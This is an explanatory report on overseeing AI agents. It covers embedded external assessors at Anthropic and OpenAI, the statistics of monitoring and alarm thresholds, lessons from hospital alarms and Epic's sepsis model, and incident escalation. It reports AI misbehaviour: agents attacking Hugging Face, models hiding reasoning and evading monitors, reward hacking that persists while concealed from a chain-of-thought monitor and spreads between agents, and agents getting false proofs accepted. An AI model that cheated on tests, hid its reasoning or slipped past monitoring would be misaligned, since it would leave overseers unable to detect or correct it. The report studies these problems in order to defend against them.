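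Auditing also depends on having definite claims to check. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, warns that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that a model may just have learned to do well on the tests. These problems are a good reason for auditors to publish their evidence as well as their verdict, so that other researchers can debate the methods.

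Auditors can also arrive too late in a model's development. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders usually tested the finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a model may do harm inside the company long before then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model reveals nothing about them.

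### Outside assessors inside AI companies

This argument gained force after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, who worked in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that the team had roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the team as colleagues.

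OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out those two organisations' terms in some detail.

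| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **Subject** | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone could detect it | The quality of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
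| **Access** | Internal tools, offices and staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and a large number of past transcripts |
| **Publication** | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the report, but cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

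METR's work at OpenAI has a narrower focus than its work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to search its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

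OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that assessors would have employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx objects that employees are the people who tell assessors what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

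Assessors' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will list the access it asked for and did not get, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These provisions help readers judge how far to trust a reassuring conclusion.

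METR's first long assessment at Anthropic, which began before the October announcement, shows both the value of such access and the difficulty of reporting on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR, which accepted no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Few outsiders could have made that estimate from public information.

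METR is a credible outsider, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had said that it would require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. For this assessment, however, it could redact any non-public information. The assessment discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing.

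Anthropic compares its scheme with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. AI companies' assessors have similar daily access but less power, because the companies invited them and negotiated the terms, whereas a bank cannot refuse examiners. A few assessors cannot read a million actions a day, so they are most useful for checking whether the company's own sampling, trend reviews and monitors work.

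### Can human review make matters worse?

Some critics think that human review can do harm by making a system look safer than it is. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies still let agencies adopt faulty algorithms by promising that someone will check them, then shift the blame to that person when the algorithms go wrong. Gaube and colleagues are also concerned about people being made responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

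Green's evidence that reviewers perform badly is strong, and the experiments on automation bias agree with it. The claim that review legitimises bad systems is harder to test, since nobody knows how many agencies would have abandoned their algorithms if they had been unable to promise human oversight. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

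The World Economic Forum article warns that reviewers may get worse over time, because people learn to judge work by doing it and an AI system takes that practice away. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may become less likely to notice a missing clause. As the system improves, people give it more work and become less able to notice its remaining mistakes. The article supports this with test scores showing how fast AI has overtaken experts, but these don't show that reviewers have become worse at judging its work. It recommends requiring reviewers to demonstrate that they can overrule the system and to do the work regularly without it, which is sensible whether or not their skills have declined.

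### Making review work

The criticisms apply most strongly when reviewers check every case and nobody tests them. Reviewers may do much better if they check fewer cases, have enough time for each and regularly face planted errors. The evidence comes mostly from medicine and psychology, and it is stronger for some of these changes than for others.

The best evidence for selective review is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program rated the risk of each mammogram. Two radiologists read those with the highest risk, and one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists in the AI group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, with 44% fewer readings. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the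 higher detection rate can't be attributed to selection alone.

The software company could try something similar with irreversible actions. In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, the company would have 8,000 irreversible actions a day. Seventeen people could read them all at a minute each. If all ten harmful actions were among them, a random sample of about 2,400 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But the selection rule could miss some harmful actions. Publishing a password, for example, may look like an ordinary file edit, and reviewers can't catch it if it isn't selected.

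Time and undivided attention matter too. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which volunteers flew a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when it varied. In a second experiment, other volunteers only had to monitor the system, and they detected its failures efficiently under both conditions. An engineer who approves an agent's requests while writing code is in the position of the volunteers in the first experiment.

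Planted errors keep reviewers from assuming that everything is fine, and they measure how much the reviewers miss. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop volunteers from overlooking rare objects. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent objects and immediate feedback helped, and the benefit lasted when the objects became rare again. Testers can challenge automated monitors in the same way. METR (2026) spent part of the spring trying to get covert attacks past Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

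If a company plants 100 errors among its approval requests and the reviewers catch 70, it can estimate that they catch between 61% and 79% of errors like those. It can then take larger samples to compensate, give reviewers fewer requests, or stop relying on reviewers for that kind of action. The estimate covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant. If a harmful change to a complex program is too subtle for the testers or the reviewers to recognise, the reviewers can pass every test and still approve it.

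## Monitoring and alarms

Random sampling would rarely find one of the software company's ten daily harmful actions. To find one in time to respond, the company needs a monitor, which can be a person, program or AI model that watches the agents' behaviour and raises alerts. A typical monitor records what the agents do, scores each action or group of actions, and raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold.

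### From behaviour to alert

A software agent leaves several kinds of evidence. The company can record its commands, the files it opens and the messages it sends. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer with access to the model can record the numerical activity inside it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. A log of commands may be enough to reveal an unauthorised action, but an unapproved strategy may be visible only in the written reasoning or in a series of actions that each look harmless.

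A monitor can use a simple scoring rule, such as giving a score of one to any command that deletes a customer database and zero to everything else. Other monitors count events, such as failed tests per hour, or use an AI model to read a whole run and rate how serious the system's behaviour is.

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose a monitor scores actions from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 50, it might catch nine of ten harmful actions and also flag 1,000 harmless ones. At 80, it might flag only 100 harmless actions but catch just six of the harmful ones. The better setting depends on how much damage a missed action does and how many alerts people can investigate.

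### Detecting a rise in errors

Some faults change how often errors happen without producing any single alarming action. Suppose the agents take one million actions a day, 1% of which normally contain a minor error that an automated test can recognise, and a bad software update raises the rate to 3%. An alert for every error would produce 10,000 alerts on a normal day, while a daily average might not show the change until midnight.

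The statistician E. S. Page (1954), in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, proposed a method for factory inspection that avoids both problems. It is now called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". The monitor keeps a running total of the evidence that the error rate has risen, and updates it after each action it checks:

**new total = max(0, old total + x)**

If the action contains an error, x = ln(p₁ / p₀). If it doesn't, x = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)). p₀ is the normal error rate, and p₁ is the higher rate that the company wants to detect. The monitor raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold, *h*.

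With error rates of 1% normally and 3% after the bad update, each error adds about 1.10 to the total and each sound action subtracts about 0.02, so 54 sound actions cancel one error. At the normal rate, errors come about once in 100 actions, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the bad update, they come about once in 33 actions, so the total climbs by an average of 0.013 per action. The monitor doesn't let the total go below zero, because otherwise a month of good results would push it far below zero and new errors would have to bring it back up before the monitor raised an alert.

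Raising the threshold *h* makes false alerts rarer but delays true ones. The average number of checked actions between false alerts is at least eʰ, which grows exponentially with *h*, while the detection delay is about *h* divided by 0.013, which grows only linearly. Adding 2.3 to *h* makes the guaranteed average gap between false alerts ten times longer and delays a true alert by about 175 actions. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other method with the same rate of false alerts has a shorter worst-case delay, provided that both error rates are known and the actions are independent.

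If the company wants at least a million checked actions between false alerts on average, it needs an *h* of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The monitor then detects the rise to 3% after about 1,050 checked actions. How long that takes depends on how many of the million daily actions the company checks.

| Share of actions checked | Detection delay | Extra errors before the alert | Guaranteed average gap between false alerts |
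|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 90 seconds | About 20 | 1 day |
| 1% | About 2.5 hours | About 2,100 | 100 days |

The guarantee understates the average gap between false alerts, which is more than 100 million checked actions under a closer approximation for these error rates. The company could lower *h* to about 9, still expect roughly a million actions between false alerts, and detect the rise after about 700.

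These delays assume that the test gives its result at once. If an error is discovered only when a customer complains, the time until the complaint adds to the delay. Smaller rises also take longer to detect. With the same settings, detecting a rise to 2% would take several thousand checked actions. CUSUM, like a trend review, misses the ten seriously harmful actions. To catch those, a monitor has to judge actions individually.

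### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company buys a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. On an average day it catches nine of the ten harmful actions, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are true is:

**(0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.001 × 999,990) ≈ 0.9%**

Fewer than one alert in 100 is true, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of actions correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because it results from the low rate of harmful actions. A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would add only one true alert a day and leave the 1,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only nine harmless actions a day, or about one in 111,000.

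Computer security researchers faced the same problem with software that looks for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson also assumed a million records a day, with one or two attacks among them. He concluded that a useful detector would have to flag fewer than one in 100,000 harmless records, and that this might be unattainable.

Checking each alert a second time can help. If a slower, more careful monitor passes on 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about eight true alerts and 50 false ones remain each day, so roughly one in seven is true. But the company would also miss about one more harmful action a day. The second monitor needs to use different evidence or evaluate the same evidence differently, or it will repeat the first one's mistakes.

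The company can also monitor a smaller group of actions in which harm is more common. If all ten harmful actions are among the 8,000 irreversible ones, the original monitor would raise nine true alerts and only eight false ones. But the monitor would miss any harmful action that the company had not classified as irreversible.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

People who receive mostly false alerts tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) studied every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms a day. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers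 examined, 89% were false.

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, said it had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, and that 80 of them ended in death. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher. Staff had missed some alarms, switched others off or turned them down, and in some cases the alarm settings were wrong.

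Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital to find out whether unnecessary alarms slow their responses. About 13% of alarms in intensive care needed a response, compared with 1% on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had produced more unnecessary alarms over the previous two hours. The study was observational, so other differences between patients or shifts may explain part of the delay. But it is reasonable for a nurse to respond slowly when 99 alarms in 100 need no action, and an even smaller share of the alerts sent to the software company's engineers would be true.

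Hospitals can remove many alarms without buying better equipment. On one ward at Boston Medical Center, staff changed the heart-rate limits and silenced warnings that usually resolved by themselves (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014). Nurses had to attend to every alarm that remained. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the hospital found no patient harmed by a missed event. The result suggests that most of the alarms had been useless, though one ward is too small to rule out a rare missed emergency.

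### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model that a University of Michigan hospital switched off during the pandemic came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. It scored patients every few minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic had reported that it was good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, but few outsiders had tested the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from Epic's model against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from before the pandemic. Sepsis developed in about 7% of the stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised alerts in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not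 given timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also flagged even more patients without sepsis. When Covid-19 arrived, the model's daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before using it. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues tested the original version on records from about 77,000 Michigan patients and found another weakness. They measured how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it, where guessing would score 50%. The model scored 87% when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria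 for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so many of its correct alerts came too late to give them new information.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of Epic's sepsis alerts with 598 emergency patients at a hospital in Cleveland. Patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and a pharmacist received the alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when they did not. The trial tested the alerts together with the pharmacist's involvement, so the alerts alone may not explain the whole improvement. The lesson for the software company is to test a monitor on the company's own records and count only the alerts that arrive early enough to change what people do.

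### AI models as monitors

Fixed rules work badly on software agents because the same command can be routine in one task and destructive in another. Companies therefore use AI models to judge the context. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, alongside ordinary security monitoring.

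OpenAI used this method to monitor its internal coding agents for the five months it reported on in 2026. Its monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, read each run's full record, including the agent's reasoning, commands and results. IT Brief Australia reported that people saw only the interactions that looked problematic, which also limited how much of employees' work others had to read. Across tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read properly. In one case, OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the flagged behaviour, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less common but didn't stop.

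The low number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, as well as other problems. That is a fairly easy test, because employees are unlikely to report problems too subtle for them to notice.

OpenAI also said that more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. This is quick for an investigation, but the software company's agents would take about 21,000 more actions in that time. A monitor with that delay can limit gradual or reversible harm, but it can't stop an agent from publishing customer records.

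#### How much the monitor covers

A monitor can miss harmful behaviour because nobody has connected it to the agent responsible. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mostly from unusual or local setups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week check inside the company in summer 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), the check led to an estimate that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was monitored before 21 July. The estimates may differ because they count different kinds of traffic, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the check.

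A monitor can catch harmful actions only among those it checks. If the software company's monitor checked 75% of actions and detected 90% of the harmful ones among them, it would catch fewer than seven of the ten harmful actions each day. Making it more accurate would not help with the 25% of actions it didn't check.

#### Monitoring in layers

Reading every run with a powerful model is expensive, so a company may run a cheap check first and use expensive ones only on suspicious cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers. The lowest is a set of activation probes, small programs that look for warning patterns in the numbers a model computes as it works. Above them are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and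 simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic.

Layers of monitoring help most when they miss different things. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, both will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but may both miss as many as 10% if they share the same blind spot. This is a particular concern when a company monitors a model with another copy of it, which might misunderstand the same code or, in the worst case, cooperate with the agent. An OpenAI researcher said that the company therefore checks each run with several monitors, including older models. Older models may be less likely to share the agent's faults, but they are also less able to understand its work.

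### Written reasoning is becoming less dependable

Many AI monitors rely on the agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. This reasoning can reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts, which gives people or automatic systems more time to respond. It is useful only if the model needs to write down its important steps and does so honestly.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that several properties on which monitoring depends were weakening. Its researchers had warned in May that this could happen, in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the changes had come faster than they expected.

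The Chinese news site Ifeng Technology describes a test of how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). It reports that the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take a strong student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. When a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down, a monitor has less to read.

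The institute also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, recent models also succeeded more often than earlier ones in getting past a monitor that saw only their actions. The researchers had told the models to do this in both cases, so the results show what the models can do, not how often they would do it in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it found no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

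OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as the company's models got better at predicting text during initial training, they also got better at reasoning without writing. Later reinforcement learning could give models more control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

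Training a model to satisfy its monitor can make the monitor less reliable. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a monitor that read models' reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers included the monitor's verdict in the training reward, models that were trained hard enough kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. Companies that want a dependable monitor therefore have a reason to keep its verdicts out of training, even though this means giving up an obvious way to discourage bad behaviour.

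#### Reading a model's internal activity

If models write down less of their thinking, monitors could look for it inside the model. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has moved towards this kind of practical safety work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team is concerned that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write. It found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

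The team has made progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on its working systems. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A translation can be wrong, and people can't easily check it against anything else. For now, internal monitors are best used alongside monitors that check actions and reasoning, since the internal ones may catch something the others miss.

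### When many agents have the same fault

The calculations so far mostly treated each harmful action as a separate event. But software agents are often copies of one model with the same instructions and tools, so one bad update or misleading document can affect all of them. Agents that read each other's work can also pass bad behaviour on to each other.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code just to pass it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could read a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. When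 the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

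Warnings worked better if they came early. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared in the networks, 30% of agents were cheating if honest agents had stayed silent, compared with 12% if honest agents had posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted.

These percentages don't predict how often agents cheat at work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest code could never pass the faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the experiments show a model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group, so a company can't rely on tests of single agents.

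Google DeepMind saw something similar among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how strongly bad behaviour spread in other incidents in 2026. Agents may have found a shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. In that case they shared a fault before they communicated, and a company would still need to check all of them for it.

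#### Checking the whole fleet

When a monitor detects one agent misbehaving, the company should immediately check the others. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the cause is something they all share. The expected number of other agents with the same fault is then about 100. Stopping only the agent that caused the alert would leave any others with the fault running.

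Staff can start with the agents that share the same model version, instructions or records, and search their recent actions for the same behaviour. They can also lower the alert threshold for a while, because harmful actions are now likely to be more common. If 100 of the next 10,000 actions are harmful, the original monitor would catch 90 of them and raise only about ten false alerts. About nine in ten alerts would be correct, compared with fewer than one in 100 on a normal day, so the company could lower the threshold to catch more harmful actions and accept some extra false alerts.

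Vaid's results suggest removing the bad example from any shared record instead of just marking it as rejected. Replacing agents that have seen it may also help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell from 70% to 39%.

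A shared cause can also produce many false alerts at once, as it did when the pandemic changed the patients that Epic's model was scoring. If 1,000 agents start using a new tool that the monitor doesn't recognise, engineers may receive 1,000 alerts within a minute. Grouping alerts by what the agents have in common lets the engineers investigate one change instead of 1,000 agents. They should still check the group for real faults before dismissing it.

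## Escalation: who is told, who decides and by when

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and Knight Capital's staff left 97 e-mails unread. Escalation means passing an alert to someone with more knowledge or authority. A company has to decide in advance who looks at an alert first, whom that person calls, who may stop the system, and what happens if nobody answers.

### From first look to severity level

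Suppose that at 3:10 a.m. the software company's monitor flags an agent copying customer records to an outside address. A reviewer on the night shift begins with triage, a quick judgement of whether the alert is real, how much harm could follow and whether the harm is still going on. The reviewer reads the agent's instructions and recent commands, and checks whether a customer asked for the export. This should take only a few minutes, because the reviewer just has to decide who needs to know, not find the cause.

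Habit can mislead people at this stage. *Being On-Call*, a guide by the engineers who keep Google's services running, gives the example of an alert that goes off for the fourth time in a week. If an outside system caused the first three, the engineer will be tempted to blame it for the fourth without checking.

A reviewer who can't dismiss an alert gives it a severity level, which determines whom to wake. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting staff, has published a generalised version of its own scale in *Severity Levels*.

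| Level | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Critical fault affecting many customers, or a flaw that exposes their data | Call an incident commander; inform executives and the public |
| SEV-2 | Many customers have serious trouble using the product | Call an incident commander |
| SEV-3 | Partial loss of function, or a fault likely to become SEV-2 | Urgent call to the team that runs the service |
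| SEV-4 | Minor fault that doesn't stop customers using the product | Low-urgency call to that team |
| SEV-5 | Cosmetic fault | A ticket for later |

A leak of customer records is a SEV-1 incident. Staff who are unsure between two severity levels must choose the more serious one, and under PagerDuty's rules they can't debate the choice until the incident is over. An unnecessary call means a few people lose some sleep, but a company that makes too many will create alarm fatigue, in which staff start to ignore alerts, as happens in hospitals.

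PagerDuty's scale mostly measures problems that customers already have. An agent trying to get around its permissions may not have harmed anyone yet, so a company that runs agents also needs levels for behaviour that could lead to harm. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promises such a scale, with triggers such as attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

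### Calling the on-call engineer

The reviewer next pages the on-call engineer, who has to be reachable throughout a shift. Google typically expects its on-call engineers to be ready to work on a system within 5 minutes if users depend on it directly, and within 30 minutes if it is less urgent. The shorter limit is needed because a service that Google promises will be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months.

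The on-call engineer may be asleep or without phone signal. Some Google teams therefore have a second engineer who receives any page the first one misses, and PagerDuty's *Being On-Call* says that an unanswered team alert is escalated within five minutes. Two missed pages in a row can use up ten minutes of the time budget.

Google also limits each engineer to two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because it found that investigating, repairing and writing up an incident takes six hours on average. One on-call post can therefore handle four incidents a day. If each of the software company's nine true alerts a day became a separate incident, the company would need three engineers on call at once, plus the reviewers who look at alerts first.

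### Incident command

When an incident needs several teams, someone has to coordinate them. Google's *Incident Response* traces its method to the incident command system, which firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires. One person, the incident commander, directs the response, assigns roles such as repairing the fault or informing customers, and keeps any role that nobody else has taken. At a fire, the first officer to arrive takes command, adds roles as the fire grows and drops them as it shrinks, so the hierarchy is strict but changes quickly. *NIMS Management Characteristic*, guidance from the US disaster agency FEMA, suggests about five people per supervisor and more supervisors when a group outgrows that.

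In PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, the commander outranks everyone on the call, including the chief executive, and even an intern can train for the job. Commanders give each task to a named person with a time limit of a few minutes, and leave reading logs and making repairs to others. They name a person because when a request begins "Can someone", everyone may assume somebody else will do it. Gaube and colleagues likewise want organisations to assign each oversight task explicitly. If an executive overrides an order, the commander asks whether the executive wants to take command. An executive who declines has to stop interrupting or leave the call.

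Google describes an outage that stopped customers in Europe from creating computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The engineer who received the first page declared an incident within half an hour, but the first responders investigated separately. More than two hours after the page, a colleague with more experience of incident command took over, assigned formal roles and called in experts from other teams. They found a plausible cause within the next hour. Google says managed incidents end sooner in its experience. The outage fits that view, though the added experts may have helped as much as the command structure.

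A commander also has authority only within their own organisation. When one company's agents break into another's computers, neither company's commander can give orders to the other company's staff.

Responders keep a record as they work. Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends a live document that several people can edit, and describes bots that copy alerts into the responders' chat. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) advises logging the state of the system, what triggered the escalation, what people did and why. At the software company, reviewers should also record the alerts they dismiss, so that people can later check how many were real.

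### Decision rights and deadlines

An on-call engineer may know what to do in an emergency but lack permission to do it. A decision right is the recognised authority to take a step, such as pausing a system, without further approval. GitLab, which hosts software projects, grants one in advance. According to its *Incident Roles*, responders can always switch a recently changed feature back to its previous setting without asking anyone. According to PagerDuty's *What is an Incident?*, any employee can start the emergency response, but this right to summon help may not include a right to stop anything.

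People should need stronger evidence to restart a system than to stop it. In May 2017 a Google developer noticed that Google Home speakers were fetching certain data 48 times a day instead of once. Suspecting a fault, the developer stopped the software release responsible, which had reached a quarter of users. The team wrongly blamed a known bug, allowed for the extra traffic and resumed the release. It reached every device on a Saturday, and users lost half of their requests that weekend. Google's review concluded that the team should have waited until it knew the cause.

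Whoever has the right to decide also needs a deadline. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, gives the example of an agent that tries to place an order worth €50,000 or more. The software holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a manager decides. If nobody answers, it takes a default action, which here is to refuse the order. If a company hasn't chosen a default, the agent usually carries on.

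### Continue or pause by default

An agent can either continue unless someone stops it or pause unless someone clears it while people look into an alert. Continuing can allow further harm if the alert is real, while pausing can delay work unnecessarily if the alert is false.

| Default | If the fault is real | If the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unless someone stops it | Harm continues until someone acts | No cost |
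| Pause unless someone clears it | Cost of the pause | Cost of the pause |

Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm that a pause would avoid, and *C* the cost of the pause. Continuing costs *p* × *H* on average. Pausing costs *C* whether or not the fault is real. Pausing is therefore the better default when:

**p × H > C**

*H* includes only harm that a pause can still prevent, so it leaves out any records that have already gone.

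Suppose the software company can pause an agent before a flagged action takes effect. A ten-minute pause costs $2 of the agent's time, and a leak of customer records would cost $50,000, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is true is greater than 1 in 25,000. About 0.9% of the monitor's alerts are true, so continuing after an alert would cost about $450 on average. The company should therefore pause the agent every time, even though more than 99% of the pauses will be unnecessary.

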